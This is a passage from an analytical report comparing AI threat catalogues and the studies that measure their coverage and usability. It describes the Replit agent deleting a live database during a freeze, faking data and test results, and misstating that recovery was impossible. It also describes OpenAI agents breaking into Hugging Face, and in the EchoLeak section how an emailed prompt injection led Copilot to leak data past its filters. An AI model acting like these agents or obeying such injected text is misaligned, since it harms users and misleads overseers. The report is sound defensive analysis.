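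The main omission is harm. CoSAI deliberately leaves out misinformation, deepfakes and harmful content, and none of the four files lists victims or losses. A finance director would have to supply her own list of harms and link it to the risks.

The tables also let maintainers check for gaps, which they can't do with a single list. A short program can print every risk that has no control, every component that has no risk and every control that addresses no risk. The maintainers can then investigate each one. If a risk has no control, either nobody knows a good defense or somebody forgot to add the link.

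Like a closed grid, the tables can't reveal a missing row. If nobody has listed an agent's memory as a component, the program won't report that it has no risks listed. The check is also easy to satisfy. The Risk Map links prompt injection to adversarial training, so prompt injection won't appear as a gap. Adversarial training makes a model harder to manipulate, but some attacks will still get through, and a company that relied on this control alone would be poorly protected.

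### Upkeep, version drift and dense links

Connecting five lists directly to one another takes ten crosswalks, but only four are needed if one list serves as a hub. The Risk Map could be that hub, since it links to ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP and STRIDE. Maintainers would have fewer crosswalks to keep up, but a reader going from ATLAS to OWASP would have to follow two links in a row through the Risk Map, and such chains often fail.

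Even four crosswalks take effort to maintain. By November 2025, CoSAI had linked 15 risks and 8 controls to the outside frameworks on what it calls a "best-effort" basis. OWASP renumbered its entries in August 2026, so most links that stored a number without the year would point to the wrong risk without looking broken.

Names also change. In October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems project to follow an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older documents still use the old name, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both. The Risk Map's role names have changed too. In April 2026, the front page of CoSAI's *Secure AI Tooling* listed two roles, Model Creator and Model Consumer, while the map's documentation had seven by June. A company that had assigned controls to "model consumers" would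 have to decide which of the newer roles it meant.

Dense links cause a less visible problem. If a weakness links to ten techniques and ten controls, those 20 links create 100 paths, and a dashboard that counts paths will make the system look thoroughly defended. Scarfone and colleagues advise recording only the strongest direct relations, because a mapping that includes every faint connection loses its value. They also recommend recording the reason for each link, which takes longer but lets a later maintainer tell whether the link still holds after one of the lists has changed.

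## The same incidents recorded in each kind of list

A company that has linked its lists still has to decide which entries to use when something goes wrong. Two cases from the summer of 2025 illustrate the problem. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had a well-documented method of attack but no known victim. In the other case, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without any attacker being involved, and there were several victims.

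### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, can read the mail and files its user can read. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by emailing its user. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public sources. The email contains instructions meant for the model. When the user later asks Copilot a question, it retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and produces an answer that sends some of the company's data to the attacker. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a rule limiting where the program may load content from.

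Fortune (2025) reported that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. Someone still has to ask Copilot a question. The attack is nearly the same as the brochure attack, but it uses an email instead of a brochure.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, though "demonstrated" would be more accurate.

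### How the official records describe it

MITRE added EchoLeak to ATLAS as case study AML.CS0059 on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the advisory. It classifies the case as an "Exercise" and lists Aim Labs, the company's research group, as the actor. This is correct, but a team that filters the case studies for "Incident" will miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injections.

The vulnerability record appeared on the day of the advisory and contains much less. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the record for CVE-2025-32711, has a one-sentence description, in which an unauthorized attacker uses AI command injection to disclose information over a network. It doesn't mention the email or the three safeguards.

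Microsoft first classified EchoLeak's weakness as CWE-77, command injection. According to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the broader code CWE-74, injection, replaced it on 20 February 2026. A search for CWE-1427, the entry for language model prompts, therefore misses EchoLeak, even though MITRE had published that entry seven months before the advisory. This is only one case, but it shows that analysts do file prompt injections under older codes, which helps explain why GCVE listed so few under CWE-1427.

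Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), while NIST's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (High). The scores differ only because Microsoft judged that the damage reached beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could alter some data, and NIST judged neither to be true. Under the standard scoring formula, changing the first judgment alone would raise NIST's score to 8.6. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether the user's mail and files count as part of Copilot, which the scores alone don't show.

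### EchoLeak in OWASP's terms

Reddy and Gujral break the attack into steps and map each to OWASP's list and to SP 800-53 controls. They use the numbers from OWASP's 2023 edition, so the table adds the nearest entries in the 2026 edition. The table also combines their three steps for getting the data out.

| Stage | 2023 entry | Nearest 2026 entry (unofficial) | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
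| An email with hidden instructions arrives | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | SI-10 input validation; SI-8 spam protection; SI-4 monitoring |
| Copilot retrieves the email while answering a question | LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency | AC-6 least privilege |
| The answer carries data out | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling; LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM10 Improper Output Handling; LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | AC-4 information flow; SC-7 boundary protection; SI-4 |
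| The answer does not mention the email | LLM09 Overreliance, possibly LLM02 | LLM07 Misinformation, possibly LLM10 | AU-3, AU-6 and AU-12, on audit records |

Spam protection is probably the weakest control, because Reddy and Gujral assume that the email looks like ordinary business mail and gets delivered. AC-4 is much stronger. It applies at the last point before the data leaves, so it can work even when the model has already followed the attacker's instructions.

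The last row fits awkwardly in the 2026 edition. Overreliance could cover a user who trusts an answer without knowing where it came from. Misinformation covers false or misleading output, but an answer that omits one of its sources may be true.

Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defenses against six parts of the attack. They refer to "our tests", but they ran no experiments and call the ratings theoretical in the caption. One rating contradicts their argument that EchoLeak fails by design if Copilot never uses outside email to answer questions about internal projects. They mark a very similar defense as failing to stop the leak. The argument is more convincing than the rating, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves.

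### EchoLeak as a record of assets

An asset record starts from what the attacker could do to each part of the system. The unofficial record here uses the asset types and capabilities from *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), which introduced Intel's method.

| Asset | Capability | How the attacker gains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and documents that Copilot searches | Contribute, then partially inspect | By sending an email, then receiving some of the data |
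| The model's input | Contribute | Copilot adds the email to the prompt |
| The model's output | Influence, partially inspect | The instructions shape the answer, and part of it reaches the attacker |
| Output details, such as an answer's sources | Influence | The answer omits the email |

Anyone who can email an employee can add to the mail that Copilot searches. A team could have filled in that part of the record before Aim Security found the flaw, and it would have been a good reason to keep outside mail apart from internal documents. The missing source also fits better in the last row than in OWASP's list.

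The record has no row for the route the data took out, because none of the eight asset types covers it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also leave exfiltration as an exercise for the reader in their example of stealing encrypted personal data. Exfiltration was a large part of the EchoLeak attack, since two of the three safeguards existed to keep data from getting out.

### Does EchoLeak belong in a list of harms?

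CSET's framework requires an entity that experienced harm, and nobody has identified one for EchoLeak. The flaw could fit CSET's other category, harm that may occur, although Microsoft fixed it before the public heard of it. The AI Incident Database stores Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) and BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), but shows no incident linked to either.

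Other lists and other editors might decide differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* covers another Copilot flaw, which reportedly let users read files without leaving an entry in the audit log. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that accepts hazards as well as incidents, and its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw that could also leak email.

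The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence that no one was harmed than it might seem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's research agent. The data leaked from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and their company's monitoring tools might have shown no trace of it. In such cases, a harm list depends on the provider noticing and reporting the leak.

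The next table compares the records of EchoLeak. "Official" means the list's maintainers or the software's vendor chose the entry, and "unofficial" means the entry follows from applying the list's definitions to the case.

| Kind of list | Entry for EchoLeak | Controls it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-centric: ATLAS | Case study AML.CS0059 (official); AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection (unofficial) | Log the model's activity; restrict its tools while it handles untrusted data | What the exposed data was worth, and to whom |
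| Vulnerability-centric: CWE | CWE-74, injection (official) | Clean outside data before another component uses it | The email, the language model and the way out |
| Vulnerability-centric: OWASP | LLM01, LLM02, LLM03 and LLM10 (unofficial) | Limit what Copilot may read; check answers before displaying them | The order of the steps, and whether anyone used the attack |
| Asset-centric: Intel's method | Contribute to inputs, influence outputs, partially inspect documents (unofficial) | Keep outside mail apart from internal documents | The safeguards that failed, and the way out |
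| Harm-centric: CSET's framework | At most, harm that may occur (unofficial) | None | The whole case, if the list accepts only actual harm |

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost records covered about 1,190 companies and more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin wrote online that the agent did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to keep live systems unchanged.

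AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results. The agent also wrongly claimed that the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss permanent, which is hard to reconcile with a delayed recovery. The AI Incident Database's version is probably more reliable, because human editors worked on it, while the OECD labels its text as AI-generated.

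Fortune also reports the agent's explanation that it panicked when its queries returned empty results. An investigator should give this little weight, because a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is true. The agent's command log and account permissions are much better evidence.

The MITRE ATLAS technique *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) covers using an agent's tools to destroy data, but its definition begins with "Adversaries". An analyst who applies the definition strictly has to leave out the Replit deletion because no adversary was involved.

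A case study from the same month shows how much that word matters. Someone slipped code intended to make an agent delete files and cloud resources into an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers. A syntax error stopped the code from working, and Amazon reported that no customer environments were affected. MITRE records this as an incident. ATLAS therefore includes a failed attempt to delete data, but its definitions exclude accidental deletions even when data is actually deleted. This restriction fits ATLAS's purpose, but a detection team shouldn't copy it, because an alarm that goes off when an agent deletes a production database is equally useful whether or not there is an attacker.

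The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications covers the case best. Aviatrix, a network security company, files the case under Excessive Agency and notes that such a failure needs no external attacker. Two of OWASP's three root causes of Excessive Agency seem to apply, since the agent had permission to change live data and ran a destructive command without anyone confirming it. The freeze evidently left the agent's access in place, since the deletion succeeded. The false claim about recovery fits Misinformation, because it was credible enough to delay a decision. CWE-1427 doesn't fit, since nobody had slipped an instruction into the agent's input.

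Intel's method lists the relevant capabilities, but none of its eight asset types covers an ordinary production database. The datasets it includes are for training, validation or retrieval. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give deletion as an example of withholding an asset, which describes the damage well. But a team using their method asks what an adversary could gain, so it might never consider its own agent. If it asked the same question about the agent, the answer would be "make arbitrary changes", and the obvious fix would be to give the agent a read-only account.

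This case fits easily in a harm list. The AI Incident Database names the parties allegedly harmed as SaaStr, Lemkin, the database's end users and developers who use Replit for live systems. Software classified the incident under MIT's taxonomy as "lack of capability or robustness", caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The first label is reasonable but might lead a reader to the wrong fix. A more capable model might still delete something, whereas a read-only account would have prevented this deletion even with the same model. The editors also link to Incident 1178, in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files. That link is more helpful than the label because it suggests that the problem isn't limited to Replit.

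| Kind of list | Can it hold the Replit deletion? | Controls it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker-centric: ATLAS | Only if the analyst disregards "Adversaries" in AML.T0101 (unofficial) | Raise an alarm when an agent destroys data | The instructions and the freeze that should have prevented it |
| Vulnerability-centric: CWE-1427 | No (unofficial) | None | The whole case |
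| Vulnerability-centric: OWASP | Yes, under LLM03 Excessive Agency and LLM07 Misinformation (unofficial) | Remove write access; enforce the freeze in code outside the model | Who lost what |
| Asset-centric: Intel's method | Partly: the capabilities fit, but no asset type does (unofficial) | Use a read-only account and a separate copy for development | The false claim that delayed recovery |
| Harm-centric: AI Incident Database | Yes, as Incident 1152 (official) | A more reliable model, judging by its MIT label | The agent's permissions |

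### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The usual assumption that the attacker is an outsider holds for Hugging Face, so an attacker-centric list is still useful to its responders, who could record each step as a technique. The list is less useful to OpenAI, which had built the intruder and was running it. OpenAI needed ways to confine and stop its own agents, and controls that keep strangers out would not have helped. ATLAS already includes attacks carried out with AI, such as LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write its commands. But MITRE names a human group, the Russian state-backed APT28, as the actor in that case. The Hugging Face case has no such group, so its record would have to name the agents as the actor and OpenAI as their developer and operator.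 The techniques could stay as they are, provided that readers take "adversary" to mean whatever carried out the steps, whether or not a person intended them.

### What a single label loses

Suppose two companies had studied both 2025 cases, but one kept only an ATLAS list and the other only a list of actual harms. With ATLAS applied strictly, the first would have recorded EchoLeak and left out Replit, while the second would have recorded only Replit. The first might then spend its budget on filtering outside text and the second on more reliable models, and each would have no record of the case that gave it a reason to spend differently.

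OWASP's list covers both cases, but it loses information in another way. Both belong partly under Excessive Agency, so a company that stored only that label would have two identical records. A count of two Excessive Agency cases would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that one calls for keeping outside mail away from internal documents and the other for removing an agent's write access.

Nobody can recover the lost facts from a label. A reader can't tell from CWE-74 that the attack arrived by email, or from MIT's "lack of capability or robustness" that the agent could write to a live database. But an analyst with a plain description of the events can assign labels from any list later. The AI Incident Database's summary of the Replit case mentions the code freeze, which none of its labels captures, and MITRE's summary of EchoLeak names the safeguards that failed.

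A company should therefore first describe what happened and in what order, what access the system had, which safeguards failed and who lost what. It can then add the labels, each with the edition of its list, so that people can search the records. The description will remain useful when the lists change. Microsoft changed EchoLeak's weakness code eight months after publishing the advisory, and an analyst who had kept only the old code would now be searching under the wrong one.

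## Studies that measured coverage and ease of use

EchoLeak and the Replit deletion exposed gaps in several kinds of list, but two cases are too few to show how large the gaps are or whether defenders work better with one list than another. Researchers have measured coverage by comparing lists against large inventories of threats, and ease of use by giving security catalogues to students and professionals and grading the results.

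### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 security frameworks on how well they cover systems in which several AI agents share memory, exchange messages and delegate work to one another. The frameworks include ATLAS, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, whose five documents include the Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

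The researchers built their own inventory of threats to score against. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative model to look for threats to each component and connection described. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, mistaken or out of scope.

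The resulting inventory has 193 main items in nine categories, with more specific threats under each item. For example, the item on how people approve agents' actions includes an attack in which someone submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that nobody will look at it until Monday and that the system will approve it automatically after two hours without a response.

Generating candidates with a model is a reasonable way to find threats that existing lists miss. But a model can also produce plausible threats that never occur, so the review matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues mention "domain experts" in their abstract but describe only one reviewer in their methods, and checking 1,700 threats at five minutes each would take one person about 140 hours. The team was also still searching the literature for evidence on each threat when it published. The inventory is therefore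 a list of threats to investigate, and some of them may not be real problems.

### What the leader's 65.3 percent means

Nguyen and colleagues then scored every framework against every item on a three-point scale. The OWASP initiative scored highest, with 65.3 percent coverage, but they also report that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. These results must use different measures, because a framework's average over all items can't be higher than its average in its best category.

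The percentage is most likely the mean score divided by three. The lowest possible score appears to be 1, since the researchers describe some scores as "above baseline" and treat 2 as the lowest acceptable average. A framework that covered nothing would then have a mean of 1 and a published coverage of 33.3 percent. Subtracting 1 from the mean and dividing by 2 would instead give that framework 0 percent. OWASP's mean would be 1.96, which gives about 48 percent by this method.

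A framework could average 1.96 by partly covering nearly every item, or by fully covering just under half of them and not covering the rest. Either way, it would not fully cover most of the inventory, which would explain how the leading framework can lack majority coverage.

The 65.3 percent figure could also be the share of items that OWASP covers at least partly, since 126 is 65.3 percent of 193. It would then need no rescaling, and "majority coverage" would have to mean full coverage. Reading the figure as a divided mean fits the rest of the paper better, because the category results are also mean scores.

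The table shows how much the floor of 1 matters. The percentages are calculated from the counts Nguyen and colleagues give for each framework, assuming that all 193 items are included. They are approximate because the researchers give a total of 174 for one of the other frameworks.

| Framework | Items above the lowest score | Mean divided by three | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that covers nothing | 0 | 33.3% | 0% |
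| Responsible AI guidelines, US Defense Innovation Unit | 12, all at the middle score | 35.4% | 3.1% |
| Cisco A2A Scanner | 28, one of them at the top score | 38.3% | 7.5% |
| AI Accountability Framework, US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 79, all at the middle score | 47.0% | 20.5% |
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | Between 93 and 185 | 65.3% | 47.9% |

Rescaling keeps the order the same but makes coverage look lower. When the mean is divided by the maximum score, the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines seem to cover a third of the threats, but they actually touch on 12 items. The weakest categories also look much worse after rescaling. Across all 16 frameworks, the mean for non-determinism is 1.231, which is 41 percent of the maximum score but only about 12 percent after rescaling. The mean for data leakage is 1.340, which drops from 45 percent to about 17 percent.

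On this scale, breadth also raises a framework's score more than detail does. The GAO's framework scores on 79 items although, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it contains no specific technical controls. Its scores come from general duties, such as keeping data secure and monitoring performance. Cisco's framework specifies how agents should prove their identity to each other and how to block replayed messages, but it scores on only 28 items because it covers a single protocol. An auditor may prefer the GAO's framework, but a developer securing that protocol would get far more from Cisco's.

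### How far the inventory decides the winner

A coverage score depends on the inventory behind it, and this inventory puts some frameworks at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI systems, so that it wouldn't repeat the contents of NIST publications, including the AI Risk Management Framework and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. They then scored those two publications, as one framework, against the resulting inventory. The instruction makes sense for finding new threats, but it means that NIST's score measures how well its documents cover the threats they were least likely to contain.

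OWASP has the opposite advantage, because its initiative is specifically about agents. The comparison also includes five OWASP documents, but only one document for each of several competitors. A large set of documents about agents should do well when measured against an inventory of threats to agents, so OWASP's lead is believable but not very informative.

The number of items in each category also affects a framework's score. Injection has only 7 items, while data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 each and together make up more than half of the inventory. If every item has equal weight, a framework that fully covered only injection would score 3.6 percent after rescaling, compared with 17.6 percent for one that fully covered only non-determinism. Few security teams would think non-determinism nearly five times as important as injection, which includes the attack that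 OWASP ranks first for language model applications.

Some of the items are also very specific. Four headings under non-determinism cover toolkits for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, and Semantic Kernel. The GAO's general framework, published in 2021, could hardly be expected to include them. Other entries describe ordinary operating problems, such as a monitoring system that doesn't separate the delay it causes from the application's own delay. Such a problem may well hide a fault, but leaving it out of a list of attacks is only a minor gap.

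A fairer test would give each category equal weight and report the new ranking. Having a different team generate an inventory and score the same frameworks would also help. If OWASP still came first, its lead would be much more convincing.

The study is still useful to someone who runs several agents and has to choose guidance. OWASP led in the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office led in development and operation, so a team could sensibly use both. Nguyen and colleagues also identify five items that none of the 16 frameworks covers, and maintainers could check those first. But the frameworks differ in length, purpose and subject as well as in how they name their entries, so the scores can't show which way of organizing a list gives the best coverage.

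### The search for threats missing from ATLAS

A generated inventory may contain threats that nobody has seen. The other kind of completeness check uses recorded cases. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) applied it to ATLAS in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. They looked for threats that appear in the AI Incident Database, research papers or software repositories but are missing from ATLAS, and called these "previously undocumented".

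| Source | What the researchers found | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Documented attacks from 2016 to 2024 | 26 attack scenarios |
| AI Incident Database | 254 results in a search for attacks | 12 attack scenarios |
| Research papers | 4,820 articles, of which they sampled 300 at random | 55 attack scenarios |
| Software repositories | 916 popular machine learning projects on GitHub, plus a database of flaws in Python software | 845 repositories |

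The 93 scenarios come from the first three sources. Foundjem and colleagues report 854 repositories in their abstract, but in their methods they exclude 82 of the GitHub projects and add 11 from the Python database, which gives 845. Five AI agents using ChatGPT-4o extracted attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of development from the papers.

The researchers report several threats that ATLAS does not cover, including stealing a model through a commercial API, extracting data that a model has memorized, and a newer attack that exploits a model's ability to compare things. In the newer attack, the attacker gets the model to judge between different versions of an attack and uses the answers to improve the next attempt. The attacker needs only the model's text output.

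Whether these are gaps depends on how narrowly a technique is defined. Model extraction already has an identifier in NIST's taxonomy, so stealing a particular company's model may be a new case of a known technique. The comparison attack is a better candidate for a gap, but a maintainer could reasonably treat it as one procedure for producing a jailbreak and leave it out, as Cisco leaves procedures out of its framework. A search for missing threats therefore needs a rule for when two descriptions count as the same technique. Otherwise, a researcher can find more gaps by describing attacks more narrowly.

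Foundjem and colleagues also compared their findings with an older version of ATLAS, which had 52 techniques. By November 2025, a month before they published, ATLAS had 84. Some of the new techniques may cover threats they had listed as missing, so it's worth checking the results against the current release before using them.

Sampling also limits what the search could find. The researchers justify their sample of 300 articles with a margin of error of 7.5 percent. A sample chosen this way is suitable for estimating how common a known attack is in the literature, but not for finding rare attacks. They read about 6 percent of the articles, so a threat described in only one article had about a 6 percent chance of entering the sample. Even a threat described in ten articles had slightly less than an even chance. The search could easily have missed the obscure threats that a completeness check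 should find.

The software repositories add little evidence about ATLAS. The most frequent problems in them were denial of service, poor input validation and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the memory reserved for it can hold. The dependencies responsible for the most severe problems included the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. These flaws can affect an AI system, but they belong in a list of weaknesses such as CWE. A list of attacker techniques can be complete without an entry for each of them.

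Two cybersecurity professionals checked the labels that placed each vulnerability in a stage of development and a layer of the system. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93, far above the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached on severity of harm. But the 0.93 measures agreement only on these labels, and placing a flaw in a layer is easier than deciding whether ATLAS already contains a threat. Foundjem and colleagues also list GPT-2 among convolutional neural networks, a different kind of model, so their other classifications need checking too.

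The study gives good reason to think that the 2024 version of ATLAS was incomplete, though it can't show how much was missing. MITRE also found new techniques in the OpenClaw investigation, which supports the same conclusion.

### Attackers, software or assets: a case study

Neither coverage study involved people using a list. For evidence on that, it is necessary to go back to research on ordinary computer systems.

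Researchers in one case study applied three popular industry approaches to threat modeling, which start from software, assets or attackers, to a prototype social network. They compared the vulnerabilities each approach identified, the risk those vulnerabilities posed and the suggested repairs. They concluded that starting from software or assets gave only a high-level analysis, while starting from attackers was better at identifying high-risk vulnerabilities and gave administrators useful suggestions for dealing with them.

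This result conflicts with Shostack's advice that people who know the software should start with it. It is weak evidence against him, though, because it comes from one small system rather than an experiment with independent groups of analysts. An approach can also do well because its tool contains better descriptions of attacks, rather than because it starts from the attacker. The researchers grouped software-centric and asset-centric modeling together, so their conclusion can't settle Shostack's argument with Peterson about assets either.

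### Air traffic professionals with and without a catalogue

In a stronger design, different people use different catalogues and outside experts grade the results. De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) did this with air traffic professionals in *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*. Labunets's doctoral thesis describes the experiment in more detail, along with an earlier one with students.

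The participants assessed the security of a remotely operated control tower, whose controllers watch the airfield through cameras and other sensors instead of a window. All of them learned the same risk assessment method from an expert and had two days to apply it. Some also received one of two catalogues.

| | Air traffic catalogue | General catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organization | BSI, the German federal office for information security |
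| Threats | 32 | 621 |
| Controls | 51 | 1,444 |
| Length | 155 pages | About 2,500 pages |

In May 2014, fifteen professionals from Italian air traffic companies worked individually to identify threats and controls for the remote tower. Two experts in air traffic security graded each person's results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A score of 2 meant that the results weren't specific to the remote tower, and a score of 4 meant that they were. The experts didn't count threats, because a participant could have copied any number of irrelevant ones from a catalogue.

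| | With either catalogue | Without a catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Security experts | Threats 4.12, controls 3.75 (4 people) | Threats 2.80, controls 2.80 (5 people) |
| People without security expertise | Threats 2.50, controls 2.50 (6 people) | No such group |

The clearest result, in the top row, is that experts with a catalogue produced much better assessments than experts without one. Both differences were statistically significant. The p-value for threats was 0.02, close to the minimum of about 0.016 possible when comparing four people with five, so the two groups' scores hardly overlapped. With so few people, though, one or two unusually good analysts in the catalogue group could account for much of the difference.

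De Gramatica and colleagues emphasized a different comparison, reporting that people without security expertise who had a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as experts without one. The data don't quite support this claim. If it were true, a small company that can't afford a security specialist could use a catalogue instead.

The scores were 2.50 and 2.80, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with only 11 people, even a fairly large difference could fail to reach significance, so Labunets also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 0.7 points. The data didn't rule out a difference that large for threats (p = 0.15) or controls (p = 0.12). The two groups may have been equally good, or the experts may have been clearly better.

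The empty cell in the table is a bigger problem, because it means that no non-experts worked without a catalogue. Non-experts with a catalogue scored 2.50, but those without one might have scored the same, in which case the catalogues would have made no difference to non-experts. The score is also low, halfway between "poor" and "fair". The experiment offers some evidence that catalogues help experts, but it can't show that they make up for a lack of expertise.

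### Does a longer list help?

The student experiment compared the two catalogues. Eighteen master's students who knew almost nothing about air traffic management worked in pairs. Five pairs used the air traffic catalogue and four used the general one.

The general catalogue has about 19 times as many threats as the air traffic catalogue, but the students who used it did no better at identifying threats. They scored 3.08 on average, compared with 3.33 for those who used the air traffic catalogue. They scored higher on identifying controls, with 3.58 compared with 3.27. Neither difference was significant, and the equivalence tests gave only weak evidence that the results were equal.

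A coverage study would have ranked the general catalogue far ahead, but its extra breadth brought no measurable benefit for these students. The professionals' comments suggest this was because readers can miss the right entry even when a catalogue contains it. One professional who had no catalogue watched colleagues use the general one and said that they "kept on getting lost in the pages" and came up with the same two or three items each time.

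The same thing happened with the links from threats to controls. Both catalogues had them, the air traffic catalogue in its descriptions and the general one in a separate section. One participant complained that the general catalogue had no direct links at all. Another, using the air traffic catalogue, found choosing controls "really a mechanical work" once the threat was clear. This matters to maintainers of AI threat lists who publish their control mappings as a separate appendix or spreadsheet, because a mapping is much easier to use if the controls appear beside the threat.

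Selecting controls "mechanically" is quick, but a reader who does so may not notice when a linked control doesn't suit the system.

Experts and non-experts also used the catalogues differently. Non-experts started from the catalogue, while experts preferred to think of threats themselves first and then check the catalogue for any they had missed. Experts also valued having common names for threats, although some found the entries too generic. A long list may be an advantage for experts, since it is easier to skim for omissions than to learn from. The student experiment can't test this because it included no experts.

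### When people prefer a list that doesn't help them

Students rated the air traffic catalogue more useful than the general one, both for threats (3.60 to 3.11) and for controls (3.66 to 3.22). These differences were significant or close to it, but the quality of the students' work was about the same with either catalogue.

The published accounts of the experiment disagree about ease of use. *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2015) reported that students found the air traffic catalogue easier to use. In her later thesis, Labunets gives average ratings that slightly favour the general catalogue (3.67 to 3.49 for threats) and finds no significant difference. The thesis has the fuller figures, so it is safer to conclude that the experiment didn't settle which catalogue is easier to use.

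An earlier paper, *A first empirical evaluation framework for security risk assessment methods* (Labunets, Massacci and Paci, 2014), also linked domain-specific catalogues to higher perceived usefulness. It comes from the same research project, so it isn't independent confirmation.

De Gramatica and colleagues found that, among the professionals, the method seemed easier to those who worked without a catalogue. They had 155 or 2,500 fewer pages to deal with, which may explain why. But the experts without a catalogue produced worse work than the experts with one, so a company that asked its staff which approach was easier could have chosen the worse one.

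Other experiments in the thesis had similar results. In one, students and security auditors tried several risk assessment methods and rated those that start from threats as easier to use than one that starts from security goals and another that starts from problems. Only about three groups used each method, too few to show which methods worked better. Participants mostly said they preferred the threat-based methods because the steps were clear, so a goal-based method with clearer steps might have done just as well.

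Labunets then compared threat-based methods that use diagrams with ones that use text and tables. In the first experiment, students identified about 50 percent more threats with diagrams. In the second, which used a different text-based method, the advantage disappeared. Students preferred the diagrams in both experiments, more clearly in the second. Across the two experiments, how useful or easy students considered a method had almost no correlation with the number or quality of the threats they identified.

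A satisfaction survey can therefore show whether people are likely to keep using a list, which matters because a list helps only if people use it. But the survey is poor evidence that they will find more threats with the list. The same caution applies to the practitioner vote behind the OWASP Top 10.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these experiments compares lists organized by technique, weakness, asset and harm. The case study on the social network comes closest, but it compared whole methods and didn't include harm. The seven-person ThreatFinderAI workshop did use threats to AI, but all participants used the same tool. The air traffic catalogues differed in subject and length, so even a large difference in their results would not have shown how best to organize a catalogue.

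A fair test would change only how the list is organized. Researchers could write up a few dozen threats to a chatbot in equal detail and arrange them in four versions, organized by attacker technique, weakness, asset and harm. They would give each version to a different group, along with a description of a system whose flaws the researchers already know. A fifth group should work without a list, a comparison the air traffic experiment lacked. The researchers could count the known flaws and false alarms each person reported, and have outside experts grade the controls each person proposed.

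The test would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. The estimates here assume that people's scores typically vary by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, the figure Labunets took from earlier studies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.7 points between two lists, researchers would need about 17 people per group, or 85 for all five groups. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 64 per group, or 320 in total, and comparing every pair of lists would take still more.

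Researchers could run the same test on language models at far lower cost to try out the materials and discard system descriptions in which every flaw is obvious. But the results couldn't replace those from people, because a model doesn't get lost in 2,500 pages the way a tired analyst does.

The groups should also include different kinds of defender. Developers might do best with a list organized by weakness and incident responders with one organized by technique, and an average over both could show no difference. A test like this would measure usability well, but it would measure completeness only against flaws that the researchers had planted or already knew about.
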